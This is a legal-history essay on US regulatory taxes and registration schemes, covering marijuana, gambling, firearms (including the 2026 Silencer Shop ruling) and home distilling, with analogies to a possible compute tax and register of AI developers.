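The payment for going without health insurance was modest, so Chief Justice Roberts could leave open how high a tax may go. Congress had tested that limit in 1937 by taxing marijuana at $100 an ounce when the buyer was unregistered. In 1951 it tested registration, the other half of the Harrison Act's design, by requiring bookmakers to give their names to the Treasury, which passed them to prosecutors. The Supreme Court upheld both taxes, but in 1968 and 1969 it held that the government could not punish people for refusing to register when registering meant confessing to a crime.

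### A tax in place of a ban

The Marihuana Tax Act became law on August 2, 1937. Its full title describes the registration and record-keeping rules as a way "to safeguard the revenue" (U.S. Congress, *To impose an occupational excise tax upon certain dealers in marihuana*, 1937).

Most of the Marihuana Tax Act followed the Harrison Act. Under the bill printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Taxation of Marihuana* (1937), importers and manufacturers paid $24 a year, doctors $1 and most other dealers $3, and all of them had to register. With exceptions for patients and a few others, nobody could transfer marijuana without an official order form. The collector wrote the buyer's name, the seller's name and the quantity on the form and kept a copy that state drug officers could inspect. Violators faced up to five years in prison, a $2,000 fine, or both.

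Under the Harrison Act, only registered people could get an order form. The Supreme Court had upheld that rule in *Nigro*, but the Treasury still doubted that it was constitutional. According to the 1969 opinion in *Leary v. United States*, reprinted by FindLaw, Treasury lawyer Clinton Hester told a House committee that the marijuana bill combined the Harrison Act with the National Firearms Act, which taxed each transfer of certain weapons at $200 without forbidding it. Because of the constitutional doubts, the marijuana bill also let anyone get an order form by paying a tax on the transfer. Registered buyers paid $1 an ounce and everyone else paid $100.

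The Senate Finance Committee expected those paying the higher rate to be "the illicit users of marihuana". The tax applied to each ounce or fraction of an ounce, so an unregistered buyer owed $100 even for a single cigarette. The government later conceded that apparently no unregistered person had ever tried to pay in advance.

### Sanchez and the $100 rate

The government sued a group of suppliers for $8,701.65 in unpaid transfer tax and interest. A district court dismissed the suit, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Sanchez* (1950). Justice Tom Clark acknowledged that Congress wanted to confine marijuana to industry and medicine and that the $100 charge closely resembled a penalty. He still upheld the tax, reasoning that a tax is valid even if it "definitely deters" the activity, raises a negligible sum, or affects something Congress might not otherwise be able to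 regulate.

Clark said the charge was not a penalty because Congress had not made it a crime to transfer marijuana to an unregistered buyer. Such a buyer could get the form by paying the tax, and the supplier became liable only if the buyer failed to pay. This reasoning fits buyers better than the suppliers whom the government had sued, because a supplier owed the tax only after a transfer without a form, which was a crime.

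Clark also had to explain why unregistered buyers were taxed at a hundred times the rate for registered ones. He reasoned that unregistered buyers were unlikely to pay, so making suppliers liable would secure the tax, stop such transfers, or help pay for detecting them. But stopping transfers raises no revenue, and the $100 rate was itself one reason buyers were unlikely to pay.

Unlike the child labor tax, the marijuana tax in *Sanchez* rose with the quantity transferred and did not depend on whether anyone knew he was doing wrong. The case therefore strongly supports a severe per-unit tax, provided that the taxpayer may lawfully proceed after paying. Congress could cite it to defend a compute tax with an ordinary rate for registered developers and a much higher rate for everyone else.

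### Registering gamblers

The Revenue Act of 1951 required people in the business of accepting bets to pay a tax of 10 percent on every bet they took, win or lose. A bookmaker who took $1,000 in bets and kept $50 after paying the winners would owe $100. He also had to pay a special tax of $50 a year and register his name, home address and places of business, and the names and addresses of everyone who took bets for him. Congress exempted betting pools at state-licensed tracks and some coin-operated machines.

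Supporters of the law said openly that they wanted to detect and punish professional gamblers, according to Oxford University Press' *United States v. Kahriger*. One legislator explained that once the federal government had identified a local lawbreaker, newspapers and churches would press the sheriff to act.

Prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged Joseph Kahriger with taking bets without registering or paying the $50 tax. The district court dismissed the case, ruling that the law invaded the states' police power. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three in *United States v. Kahriger* (1953).

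Justice Stanley Reed first had to distinguish *United States v. Constantine*, a 1935 decision in which the Court struck down a special $1,000 tax on liquor dealers who broke state law. He wrote that Congress had taxed those dealers because their business was illegal, whereas every bookmaker owed the gambling tax whether or not state law allowed the business. In practice the difference was small, because nearly every state banned most gambling and Congress had exempted much of the gambling that was legal.

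Kahriger also pointed out that the Treasury had collected only $4,371,869 from the tax, about 1 percent of the $400 million a year Congress had expected. Reed replied that this was still far more than the $914,910 from the taxes on narcotics and marijuana or the $28,911 from the tax on firearms. He also found nothing in the law "extraneous to any tax need". The required names and addresses plainly help a collector, and Congress already required them from tobacco dealers and owners of stills.

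Reed did not discuss a separate law that required the Treasury to give prosecutors the names of people who had paid special taxes. That law was older than the gambling tax, but the 1951 committee reports show that Congress wanted prosecutors to have these lists. The register would pass the test in *Linder*, because a collector has to know who owes the tax. But giving the list to a county prosecutor collects no tax, and it gives every bookmaker in a state that bans gambling a reason not to register.

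### Jackson's doubts and the dissents

Justice Robert Jackson joined the majority with open misgivings. He thought Congress was trying "to tax out of existence the professional gambler" because prosecution had failed. Americans mostly assess their own taxes honestly, he wrote, and the government would lose their good will if it used taxes for moral reform. He voted to uphold the law because he expected Congress to notice its harm soon, while a decision that weakened the taxing power might do lasting damage.

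Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting, wrote that Congress may use a tax to control indirectly what it could regulate directly, such as interstate commerce. When Congress has no such power, he argued, courts should not ignore an obvious attempt to control conduct merely because Congress has wrapped it in "the verbal cellophane of a revenue measure". He thought the enforcement rules revealed such an attempt, since Congress had designed them for "the systematic confession of crimes" that states would then prosecute. Justice William Douglas agreed that Congress was trying to control conduct that the Constitution left to the states.

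Justice Hugo Black, joined by Douglas, relied on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from forcing people to give evidence against themselves in criminal cases. He called the law a "squeezing device". A Pennsylvania bookmaker had to either admit to a state crime by registering or commit a federal crime by not registering.

Reed answered that the privilege covers only past acts, and that the law merely told people what they had to do if they wanted to take bets in the future. Two years later, in *Lewis v. United States*, the Court added that a gambler could avoid incriminating himself by not gambling.

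### When registering means confessing

The U.S. Supreme Court abandoned that reasoning in *Marchetti v. United States* on January 29, 1968. A Connecticut jury had convicted Marchetti of failing to register, failing to pay the $50 tax, and conspiring to evade it. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that Congress may tax illegal activities but may not punish someone for refusing to supply evidence against himself.

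The legal standard is whether a person faces a "real and appreciable" danger of incrimination, not an imaginary one. Harlan found that danger by looking at whom the law targeted and who received the information.

Nearly everyone who had to register was breaking some law, so gamblers were a group "inherently suspect of criminal activities". Registering also created evidence, because the Treasury gave its lists of registrants to prosecutors and state courts often admitted the tax stamps at trial. Georgia had made buying a stamp prima facie evidence of professional gambling, enough to convict unless the defendant rebutted it. Chattanooga, Tennessee, had made it an offense to possess one.

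Harlan rejected the idea that the privilege covers only past acts. Someone who bought a stamp declared that he meant to gamble, and that declaration could help convict him of conspiracy immediately and of gambling later. Harlan also found it irrelevant that the buyer could have chosen another business, since the privilege protects "the guilty and imprudent as well as the innocent and foresighted".

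The government argued that the required-records rule covered Marchetti's information. Under that rule, the Court had held in 1948 that a fruit wholesaler could not withhold sales records that wartime price controls required him to keep. Harlan replied that the wholesaler's records were ordinary business records with a public aspect, in a mostly noncriminal area of regulation, whereas Marchetti had to create new information about conduct that was almost always criminal.

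The government also suggested letting registration continue while barring prosecutors from using the information. Harlan declined because Congress had plainly wanted prosecutors to have it, and only Congress could give up that access.

In *Grosso v. United States* (1968), decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this reasoning to the 10 percent tax, which required bookmakers to file monthly returns on bets they had already taken. No statute required the Treasury to share these returns, but it did. Harlan added that a gambler who claimed the privilege against self-incrimination still owed the tax. The government could try to collect it but could not convict him for failing to pay.

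The old firearms register applied mainly to people who had broken the rules for making, importing or receiving a weapon. As Harlan explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Haynes v. United States* (1968), people who had followed those rules did not have to register the weapon again. The Court did not strike down the register, because it also covered some people who had not broken those rules, such as someone who found an abandoned gun. The Court instead gave those who properly claimed the privilege against self-incrimination a complete defense to prosecution.

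### Why the stricter drug law survived

Timothy Leary, a psychologist known for promoting psychedelic drugs, drove to the Mexican border in December 1965 and turned back. Customs officers at Laredo, Texas, found a small amount of marijuana in his car and on his daughter. A jury convicted him of offenses including transporting it without paying the transfer tax.

Possessing marijuana was then a crime in every state. Those who could lawfully have it, such as doctors and licensed manufacturers, either registered or did not need a form. Only people who were probably breaking state law would apply for the $100 form, and their applications would go into files open to state police. The Court therefore reversed the conviction in *Leary*.

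The government argued that Leary would not have had to incriminate himself, because the Treasury would never have given him a form. The Court rejected this argument because Hester's testimony and the text of the act showed that Congress meant to tax purchases like Leary's, not forbid them. Congress had made the forms available to everyone to protect the act from a different constitutional challenge, but doing so exposed the act to Leary's self-incrimination claim.

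The Harrison Act did not have this problem, because it gave unregistered buyers no lawful way to buy. In *Minor v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had sold heroin to an undercover agent without the required form. Justice Byron White reasoned that the buyer could not have obtained a form, so the seller had no lawful way to make the sale and never had to choose between obeying the law and incriminating himself.

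Douglas, joined by Black, dissented for much the same reason McReynolds had given in 1928. He argued that the government was punishing a man for lacking a form it refused to issue, and that this had nothing to do with collecting a tax. White replied that the Court had long treated the rule as a valid revenue measure, and that other federal powers would support it even if it were a flat ban. Douglas objected that Congress had enacted a tax, whatever else it might have done.

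### How Congress repaired the firearms register

Justice William Brennan, concurring in the 1968 gambling cases, pointed out that Congress could avoid the problem by asking everyone the same neutral questions, keeping the answers confidential, or granting immunity. Congress rewrote the firearms law later that year.

According to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Freed* (1971), only lawful makers, manufacturers and importers now registered weapons. To transfer one, the owner had to get federal approval by submitting an application that identified the buyer and included the buyer's fingerprints, photograph and a police certificate that the buyer intended a lawful use. A person who already held an illegal weapon could not register it, so the law did not require him to confess to having it, though possessing it was still a crime.

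Congress also barred prosecutors from using the information to prove that the person who supplied it had committed any offense before or at the time of filing. In practice, officials did not share it with other agencies.

Freed and others, charged with possessing unregistered hand grenades, argued that the new register was no better than the old, but all nine justices disagreed. The limits on evidence protected applicants against prosecution for past and present offenses, and the Court saw no substantial danger from future ones. Applicants could still incriminate themselves if they later committed a crime with the weapon, but someone seeking it for a lawful purpose had little reason to expect that.

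### Could an AI developer refuse to register?

An AI company could not use Marchetti's defense, because the Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an employee who holds a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate him. He may refuse to testify about his own conduct, but the company would then have to find someone else to complete the registration form.

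Training a model is lawful, so a register of developers would not single out suspected criminals. A request for the number of chips used and the hours they ran would mostly cover records the business already keeps for billing.

The privilege could matter to an individual if some training became a crime. Suppose Congress banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP without a license and separately taxed every run above 10^25. A programmer who rented chips in his own name and trained an unlicensed model would reveal a crime by filing an accurate return. If most taxpayers were acting lawfully, he would probably still have to file and could refuse only the incriminating answers, as the Court held for a bootlegger's income tax return in 1927. If Congress instead created a special return and a higher rate for unlicensed runs, and let prosecutors see the returns, his position would closely resemble Leary's.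 He could refuse to file without committing a crime, though he would still owe the tax.

Congress could prevent this by limiting how prosecutors use the returns, as it did for firearms. It could also require data centers to report their customers' training runs. In *Minor*, White observed that a seller exposed by a buyer's form has not ordinarily incriminated himself. By the same reasoning, a programmer would have difficulty claiming self-incrimination over a report from his data center.

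## Firearms registration after the tax fell to zero (1934 to 2026)

Changes Congress made in 1968 protected the firearms register from the self-incrimination defense, but the register still depended on the taxes it helped to collect. In July 2025 Congress cut most of those taxes to zero and left the register in place. Thirteen months later a federal judge in Texas held that the registration rules for the untaxed weapons no longer had a constitutional basis.

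### How the National Firearms Act worked

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934 in response to Prohibition-era gang violence. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF* (2026), the Act covers machine guns, silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, "destructive devices" such as missiles and poison gas, and a catch-all category, "any other weapon", which includes guns disguised as pens. It does not cover ordinary handguns and rifles.

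Anyone who transferred one of these weapons owed a $200 tax, about $5,000 in today's money, and for most of the Act's history anyone who made one owed the same. Importers, manufacturers and dealers also owed a special annual tax. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has described the $200 taxes as "explicitly intended" to tax the weapons out of existence.

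To transfer a silencer, the owner applied to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) with a detailed description of it. The buyer supplied fingerprints, a photograph and a home address, sent a copy of the application to the chief local law enforcement officer, and waited for approval, which could take weeks. Someone building a silencer at home filed a similar form and engraved a serial number on it. ATF entered every weapon in a central register with its owner's name and address. Possessing an unregistered weapon could bring ten years in prison, a $10,000 fine and loss of the weapon.

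The $200 tax was prohibitive at first, but Congress never raised it, and inflation slowly made it affordable. By 2025, owners and dealers were transferring about 2.2 million of these weapons a year.

### Sonzinsky and the dealer tax

The first constitutional challenge to reach the Supreme Court came from Sonzinsky, an Illinois dealer charged with failing to pay the special tax, then $200 a year for dealers. He argued that the tax was really a penalty meant to suppress the trade, and that regulating the trade was a matter for the states. As evidence, he cited the combined burden of the taxes on manufacturers, dealers and each transfer.

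The Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937). Justice Harlan Fiske Stone considered only the dealer tax, because each tax "is on a different activity and is collectible independently of the other". The Court counted 27 dealers who had paid it in 1934 and 22 in 1935, when it raised $4,400. Stone thought that was enough revenue, and refused to look for hidden motives behind the tax.

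Stone also distinguished the dealer tax from the child labor tax. Congress had not attached a code of conduct to the dealer tax or treated the dealer's business as a crime. It had required dealers to register, which he called "obviously supportable as in aid of a revenue purpose".

*Sonzinsky* did not cover the rules for individual weapons. Lower courts later upheld those rules by connecting them to the taxes on making and transferring weapons. In 1971, for example, the Fifth Circuit reasoned that registering a weapon helped the government collect the tax on its next transfer. That reasoning works only if the next transfer is taxable.

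### Why Congress cut the tax and kept the register

Republicans in Congress had meant to remove some of these weapons from the National Firearms Act altogether. In May 2025 the House passed a version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill, that would have removed silencers. The Senate Finance Committee's draft would also have removed short-barreled rifles, short-barreled shotguns and the statutory category "any other weapons".

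The bill was moving through budget reconciliation, a procedure that limits debate in the Senate, so a simple majority could pass it. Ending debate on an ordinary bill takes 60 of the 100 senators, which allows a minority to block it.

In exchange, the Senate restricts what such a bill may contain. Under the Byrd rule, any senator may object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or that changes them in a way "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The Senate then needs 60 votes to keep the provision. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether a provision breaks the rule.

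In late June 2025 the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that removing the weapons from the Act violated the Byrd rule. She gave no public reasons, but she probably considered the lost revenue incidental to ending federal registration. Republicans lacked the 60 votes to waive the rule, so they cut the taxes to zero instead, which plainly changed revenue. *ATF Drops CLEO Notification from Form 1 NFA Applications*, on the gun-rights site AmmoLand, criticizes the party for letting "an unelected bureaucrat" defeat the original plan.

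The parliamentarian's advice is hard to reconcile with the argument government lawyers had made in court for decades, that the register existed to protect the tax. If that had been its main purpose, repealing the two together would have been ordinary tax legislation. The Senate instead treated the register as gun regulation with a tax attached, so Congress repealed the tax that gave the register its constitutional basis and left the register in place.

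President Trump signed the bill on July 4, 2025, and the new rates applied from January 1, 2026.

| Tax | Before 2026 | From January 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Making or transferring a machine gun or destructive device | $200 | $200 |
| Making or transferring a silencer, short-barreled rifle or short-barreled shotgun | $200 | $0 |
| Making "any other weapon" | $200 | $0 |
| Transferring "any other weapon" | $5 | $0 |
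| Special tax on importers and manufacturers, per year | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Special tax on dealers, per year | $500 | $500 |

A simple majority could also enact a compute tax through reconciliation, and a later majority could cut it to zero the same way. But neither majority could easily use reconciliation to create or repeal a register of AI developers if the register's main purpose was safety.

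### The health insurance precedent

Congress had done something similar in 2017, when it used reconciliation to cut the payment for going without health insurance to zero but left in place the provision that people "shall" have insurance. Texas and other states sued, arguing that the Supreme Court had upheld this requirement only as a tax and that a charge of zero was not a tax.

The Fifth Circuit agreed, two to one, in *Texas v. United States* (2019), because the payment no longer raised the revenue that Chief Justice Roberts had treated as essential. Judge Carolyn King dissented. She thought that a requirement with no penalty did nothing, so Congress needed no particular power to keep it in the statute.

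In 2021 the Supreme Court reversed the decision, 7–2, because the challengers had no standing, meaning that they had not shown an injury that a court could remedy, since ignoring the requirement carried no penalty. The majority therefore did not decide whether a zero tax is a tax. Justice Alito, joined in dissent by Justice Neil Gorsuch, did, and said that it is not a tax.

Neither obstacle prevented a challenge to the firearms register. Someone who built an unregistered silencer in January 2026 owed no tax but still risked ten years in prison. That risk was a clear injury to sue over, and it meant the law plainly still had an effect.

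### No revenue, no taxing power

The challengers filed *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF* on the day Trump signed the bill. They included Brady Wetz, a gun enthusiast in San Angelo, Texas, along with manufacturers, gun-rights groups and 15 states. Judge James Wesley Hendrix combined their case with a similar one, *Jensen v. ATF*, and ruled for the challengers on August 5, 2026.

Hendrix first wrote that the application and registration rules had helped to collect the $200 taxes, but that for the four untaxed categories there was now "simply no revenue to be had". He relied on *Texas v. United States*, whose reasoning about taxes the Supreme Court had not overturned, and on *McNutt*, a 2026 Fifth Circuit decision against the federal ban on home distilling.

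In 1986 Congress banned private possession of newly made machine guns, and ATF stopped accepting the tax on them. A defendant named Ardoin argued that the government could not punish him for failing to register a weapon it refused to tax or register. The Fifth Circuit upheld his conviction in *United States v. Ardoin* (1994), reasoning in part that Congress had a "preserved, but unused, power to tax" the weapons. A lawyer could make the same argument about silencers, since Congress can raise the tax rate again at any time.

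The comparison with machine guns is weaker than it looks because the $200 tax on them remained in the statute after 1986, even though ATF would not accept payment. The 2025 law set the rate for silencers at zero, so there is no tax liability for the registration rules to protect. If the possibility of a future tax were enough to justify registration, Congress could require the owners of anything to register by enacting a tax of zero dollars.

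### Could the dealer tax support the register?

The government had a better argument based on the special tax on dealers and manufacturers, which Congress had left at $500 or $1,000. An ATF employee explained in sworn statements that the register helped to collect this tax because the applications alert ATF to people who repeatedly transfer or make silencers. Such people may be operating as dealers or manufacturers without paying the tax.

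Hendrix replied that Congress had created two separate systems. Businesses register under their own section of the Act, which nobody had challenged, while the rules for individual weapons are grouped with the taxes on making and transferring them. He quoted the "reasonable relation" test from *Doremus* and found no such relation between the weapons rules and the dealer tax.

That is a stricter reading of *Doremus* than Justice Day gave it in 1919. ATF's explanation was at least as plausible as Day's worry about untaxed resale, and ATF, unlike Day, gave some figures.

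Hendrix thought the figures helped the challengers. Between 2016 and 2020, businesses that owed the special tax made 87.5 percent of the silencers, 88 percent of the short-barreled rifles and 98.5 percent of the short-barreled shotguns. He concluded that the weapons rules could help collect the dealer tax in only about 1 to 12 percent of cases. In 2025 ATF rejected 691 applications because of problems with the special tax, equal to about 0.03 percent of the year's 2,195,034 transfers.

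These percentages prove less than Hendrix suggested. Rules against evasion always aim at a minority, and the eighth of silencers that came from other makers is where a tax collector would look. If all 691 rejections had involved one unpaid year of the tax, the sum at stake would have been between $345,500 and $691,000. That is far more than the dealer tax raised when the Court upheld it in 1937, even after inflation. (Some of the 691 may have involved other problems.)

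The breadth of the rules better supports his conclusion. A hobbyist who made one silencer for himself would never owe the dealer tax, yet he had to submit fingerprints and wait for permission. Congress could find untaxed businesses by requiring a report from anyone who makes or sells more than a few of these weapons a year. Under the approach in *Linder*, that narrower rule should survive, but requiring everyone to get prior approval would be hard to justify.

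Hendrix applied a similar standard, which he took from *McNutt*. The government also relied on the Necessary and Proper Clause, so he asked whether the rules were "plainly adapted" to collecting the dealer tax, not merely whether they had some rational connection with it. Borrowing an example from the challengers, he reasoned that under the government's theory, Congress could tax grocers one dollar a year and then demand an application and fingerprints from anyone who wanted to possess broccoli, in case that person was secretly a grocer. McReynolds had made much the same point about tobacco, diamonds and silk in a 1928 dissent.

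The 1968 change also weakened the government's case by limiting how prosecutors could use registration information. Hendrix reasoned that ATF therefore could not defend the register as a way to prosecute people who evaded the dealer tax. He put this too broadly, since the limit does not cover later offenses or prevent ATF from collecting the tax in a civil case. But it does make the register less useful for enforcing the tax.

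### Does Congress have to name its power?

The government's last argument was that the commerce power would support the rules even if the taxing power did not, because manufacturers sell silencers across the country. This especially threatened the challengers' case because they had attacked the rules as a whole, which required them to show that the rules were invalid in every application. If the government could rely on the commerce power, a single sale from a factory in Utah to a buyer in Texas would probably defeat their challenge.

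Hendrix refused to consider whether the commerce power reached such sales because he found that Congress had never used it for these rules. The 1934 preamble describes a law to tax certain weapons. The rules are part of the Internal Revenue Code, under the heading "Taxes", and do not mention interstate commerce. Two other provisions of the Act do refer to interstate transport or imports, which suggested to him that Congress had chosen its words deliberately. Congress had also passed separate gun laws, now mainly the Gun Control Act of 1968, that relied openly on the commerce power.

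Hendrix accepted that Congress need not announce which power it is using. The Supreme Court held in *Woods v. Cloyd W. Miller Co.* (1948), a case about rent control after the Second World War, that a law's validity "does not depend on recitals of the power which it undertakes to exercise". But in his view, a court must be able to tell from the statute which power Congress relied on. He noted that in *Woods* the Court had found Congress's reliance on its war power plain from the record.

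The health insurance decision is hard to reconcile with this approach. The statute contained findings about interstate commerce, yet the Court upheld the payment under the taxing power. Hendrix answered that Roberts had first checked that the law could fairly be read as a tax. That is true, but Roberts was asking what the payment did, not which power Congress had in mind. A judge who asked the same question about the firearms rules would find that they control the manufacture and sale of goods in a national market.

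A law may need to look like a tax to count as one, because a tax is a particular kind of law. A regulation of commerce has no comparable form. Congress can regulate an activity that is part of interstate commerce or substantially affects it, even if the statute does not mention commerce. Limiting the law to interstate sales helps to keep it within the commerce power, but Hendrix himself acknowledged that a phrase doing so is "not strictly necessary".

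Justice White's remark in *Minor* that other federal powers would support the narcotics order forms also counts against Hendrix. It was only a secondary argument, but it conflicts with the idea that a law passed as a tax can be upheld only as a tax.

Hendrix's best Supreme Court authority was *Florida Prepaid* (1999), in which the Court refused to uphold a law under one part of the Constitution because Congress had explicitly relied on others. But that law let people sue states for damages. The Court requires Congress to be unusually clear when it removes a state's immunity from such suits, and has not generally required this for ordinary regulation of private business.

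*Ardoin* was another obstacle, because in that case the Fifth Circuit said the firearms law could rest on the taxing power "or on the power to regulate interstate commerce". Hendrix dismissed the commerce ground as dicta because the taxing power had already decided the case. He added that it conflicted with earlier Fifth Circuit decisions and predated *Lopez*, which narrowed the commerce power in 1995. His dicta argument is doubtful, because the Fifth Circuit ordinarily treats alternative grounds for a decision as binding. *Lopez* is a stronger reason to reconsider whether the commerce power covers homemade silencers than whether it covers silencers sold across state lines.

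A democratic argument supports Hendrix's side. Judge Jacques Wiener argued in his separate opinion in *Ardoin* that if judges move a law from one power to another, they may give it a scope that legislators never voted for. Courts read the commerce power so narrowly in 1934 that Congress could hardly have expected it to support a national register of weapons. But Congress rewrote the Act in 1968, when courts read that power very broadly. The events of 2025 are also unclear evidence of what Congress wanted, since a majority in each chamber apparently hoped to end registration for at least some of the weapons but the Senate's rules prevented it.

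The holding on the commerce power is therefore the part of the decision most likely to fail in a higher court. If Congress wanted a register of AI developers to outlast a compute tax, it could avoid the dispute by putting the register in a separate section, limiting it to companies that sell across state lines, and stating reasons for it other than revenue.

### The injunction and what followed

Hendrix barred the government from enforcing the rules against the challengers but not against everyone. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court had ruled that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions protecting people outside the case. Hendrix's order covered the 15 states, the members of the gun groups, and customers when they bought from a company that was a party or a member of one of the groups. It left out the buyers' families and the groups' unspecified "supporters".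 Hendrix did not decide whether the rules also violated the Second Amendment right to bear arms.

The judge delayed the order for seven days so that the government could ask a higher court to suspend it. The Justice Department let that deadline pass, as Lickenbrock (2026) reports in *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement*, an article for the gun-control group Everytown. The department had 60 days to appeal and decided not to, so neither the Fifth Circuit nor the Supreme Court will review the ruling in this case.

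On October 9 the department went much further than Hendrix had, when ATF (2026) announced that it would not enforce the application, approval and registration rules for the untaxed weapons against anyone. Its director, Robert Cekada, told the Associated Press that this was the "best and fairest thing to do" because it avoided a patchwork of rules (Durkin Richer, 2026, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*). Machine guns and destructive devices remain subject to the $200 tax and the full registration system.

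Other gun laws still apply. Licensed dealers must run background checks under the Gun Control Act, and some states restrict the weapons. But Lickenbrock (2026), in *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA "Liberty and Justice For All"*, points out that private sellers can now transfer silencers without a background check in states that do not require one.

People who rely on the new policy take a risk because the registration rules remain in the statute. *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act* (Lickenbrock, 2026) quotes ATF guidance warning that enforcement could resume, for example because "Congress could impose a new tax on NFA firearms". The owner of an unregistered silencer would then possess contraband, and federal law generally offers no way to register it afterward.

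A new tax could be small. At $5, the old rate for transferring "any other weapon", the 2.2 million transfers of 2025 would have yielded at most $11 million, and less after exemptions. That would easily satisfy *Sonzinsky*, where $4,400 was enough. It would be harder to decide whether fingerprints and weeks of waiting are plainly adapted to collecting a $5 tax. Justice Day would probably have found that they are, but Hendrix's opinion suggests that a judge in Texas might now disagree.

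Two similar suits, *Brown v. ATF* in Missouri and *Roberts v. ATF* in Kentucky, were pending in other federal courts when Hendrix ruled. His decision does not bind the judges in those cases, who could take a different view of the commerce power. They may first have to decide whether the dispute is still live, now that the government has stopped enforcing the rules.

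## The home distilling ban before the Supreme Court (2026)

The Texas judge who ruled on silencers took his standard for supporting rules from *McNutt v. US Department of Justice*, a case about hobbyists who wanted to make whiskey at home. Judge Edith Jones (2026) held for the Fifth Circuit in *McNutt* that Congress could not protect its liquor tax by banning stills in homes. Eleven days later, another federal appeals court upheld the same ban. The Supreme Court has agreed to resolve the conflict, so it will have to consider again how closely a supporting rule must serve the collection of a tax, as McReynolds did in *Linder*.

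### The tax and the ban

Congress first taxed distilled spirits in 1791, when Alexander Hamilton wanted money to pay the debts of the Revolution. Today the general rate is $13.50 per proof gallon, a gallon of liquor that is half alcohol. The tax attaches as soon as the spirit exists, so a hobbyist who made ten proof gallons a year would owe $135 a year at that rate.

Distillers evaded the tax from the start, and in 1794 resistance in western Pennsylvania became the Whiskey Rebellion. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its request for Supreme Court review, cites later evidence of evasion. In 1866 the Treasury Secretary reported that people were making rum in small stills hidden in attics and cellars in large cities. The next year a House committee estimated that at least seven-eighths of all spirits made in the country had escaped the tax.

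Congress banned stills in dwelling houses in July 1866 and tightened the location rules in 1868. The ban now covers any dwelling house, any shed, yard or enclosure connected with one, boats, and premises where people make beer or wine or sell liquor. Anyone who uses a still to make spirits in one of these places, or keeps one there intending to, faces up to five years in prison, a $10,000 fine, or both.

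Distillers have to follow many other rules wherever they work. They must register their stills, get a permit and put up a sign outside. They must also give the Treasury keys to their premises, and its officers may enter at any hour. The maximum penalty for having an unregistered still is the same as for having a still at home.

### McNutt: a ban that raises nothing

Scott McNutt makes fuel alcohol under a federal permit in a shed 261 feet from his house, and he also wants to distill spirits to drink. In 2014 the Treasury's Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau warned him that unlicensed distilling was a crime. He sued in December 2023 with three other hobbyists and the Hobby Distillers Association, which had more than 1,300 members. Their lawyer had asked the bureau about permits for distilling at home, and an official said the bureau would not consider them.

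A federal district judge ruled for McNutt and the association in 2024, and a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit unanimously agreed on April 10, 2026. Judge Jones first considered the taxing power alone. She wrote that laying and collecting a tax means charging people money, but the ban imposes no charge. It also prevents the taxed product from being made, so she called it an "anti-revenue provision". She added that, as Chief Justice Roberts had said in the health insurance case, a tax leaves people a lawful choice to act and pay, which these hobbyists did not have.

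That part of the ruling is not very controversial. The judge who upheld the ban in the other case agreed that the taxing power alone could not support it. The harder issue was whether the Necessary and Proper Clause could.

The Necessary and Proper Clause covers laws that are "plainly adapted" to carrying out one of Congress's powers, a phrase from McCulloch v. Maryland (1819). Jones held that the home ban was not plainly adapted to collecting the liquor tax because it reduced revenue. She contrasted it with the rules on licensing, bottling and labeling, which let people make spirits and help officials measure them. Congress could also license home distillers and punish those who cheated. She also mentioned the 1867 House report's idea of taxing each distillery on its capacity. Distillers would then gain nothing by understating their output, but they could still evade the tax by hiding their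 stills.

Jones also found the ban improper because it intruded on the states' police power. She wrote that if Congress could ban an activity at home merely because homes make tax evasion easier, it could forbid home businesses and make remote work a crime.

Some of her reasoning is far too broad. She objected that the challenged provisions "tax nothing", but neither does a registration form or a duty to keep records. If a supporting rule had to raise money by itself, almost none would survive. Her better, narrower argument is that a record of sales helps the Treasury collect tax on goods that people may lawfully make, while a ban removes the goods.

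### Ream: a tax that distillers had always evaded

John Ream, an aerospace engineer who owns a brewery in Ohio, wants to make whiskey at home. On April 21, 2026, the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, rejected his challenge to the federal home distilling ban in *Ream v. U.S. Dep't of the Treasury*. Judge Raymond Kethledge (2026) wrote the opinion, and Judge Eugene Siler joined it. The third judge, Andre Mathis, thought Ream lacked standing and did not discuss whether the ban was valid.

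Kethledge used a more lenient standard than Jones. In *Felsenheld v. United States* (1902), the Supreme Court had upheld a ban on putting coupons or prizes in packages of taxed tobacco. It said Congress could adopt any rule for making and handling taxed goods "which is not in itself unreasonable". Kethledge thought the home distilling ban easily met this standard. A still is easier to hide in a house than in a building used only for distilling, and officers face greater legal and practical obstacles when searching a house at night.

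Kethledge quoted James Garfield, the future president, who had told the House that a small still could be hidden among the machinery of a large brewery, where inspectors would have trouble reaching it. Congress banned stills in breweries for that reason, and Kethledge thought the argument was even stronger for homes.

Ream argued that the ban cost the Treasury money because he would gladly pay the tax. Kethledge replied that for every home distiller who paid, many others would not, and that home whiskey would replace some of the taxed whiskey that people buy from licensed distilleries. He noted that Ream had not offered to hang a sign on his house or give the Treasury his keys.

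Kethledge limited his ruling by calling it "factbound". He relied on a record of evasion "as old as the Republic itself" and on the month of testimony that the House committee heard before the 1868 act. Under his reasoning, Congress could not put a nominal tax on bread and then ban home baking, because it would have only a theory that home bakers might not pay the tax.

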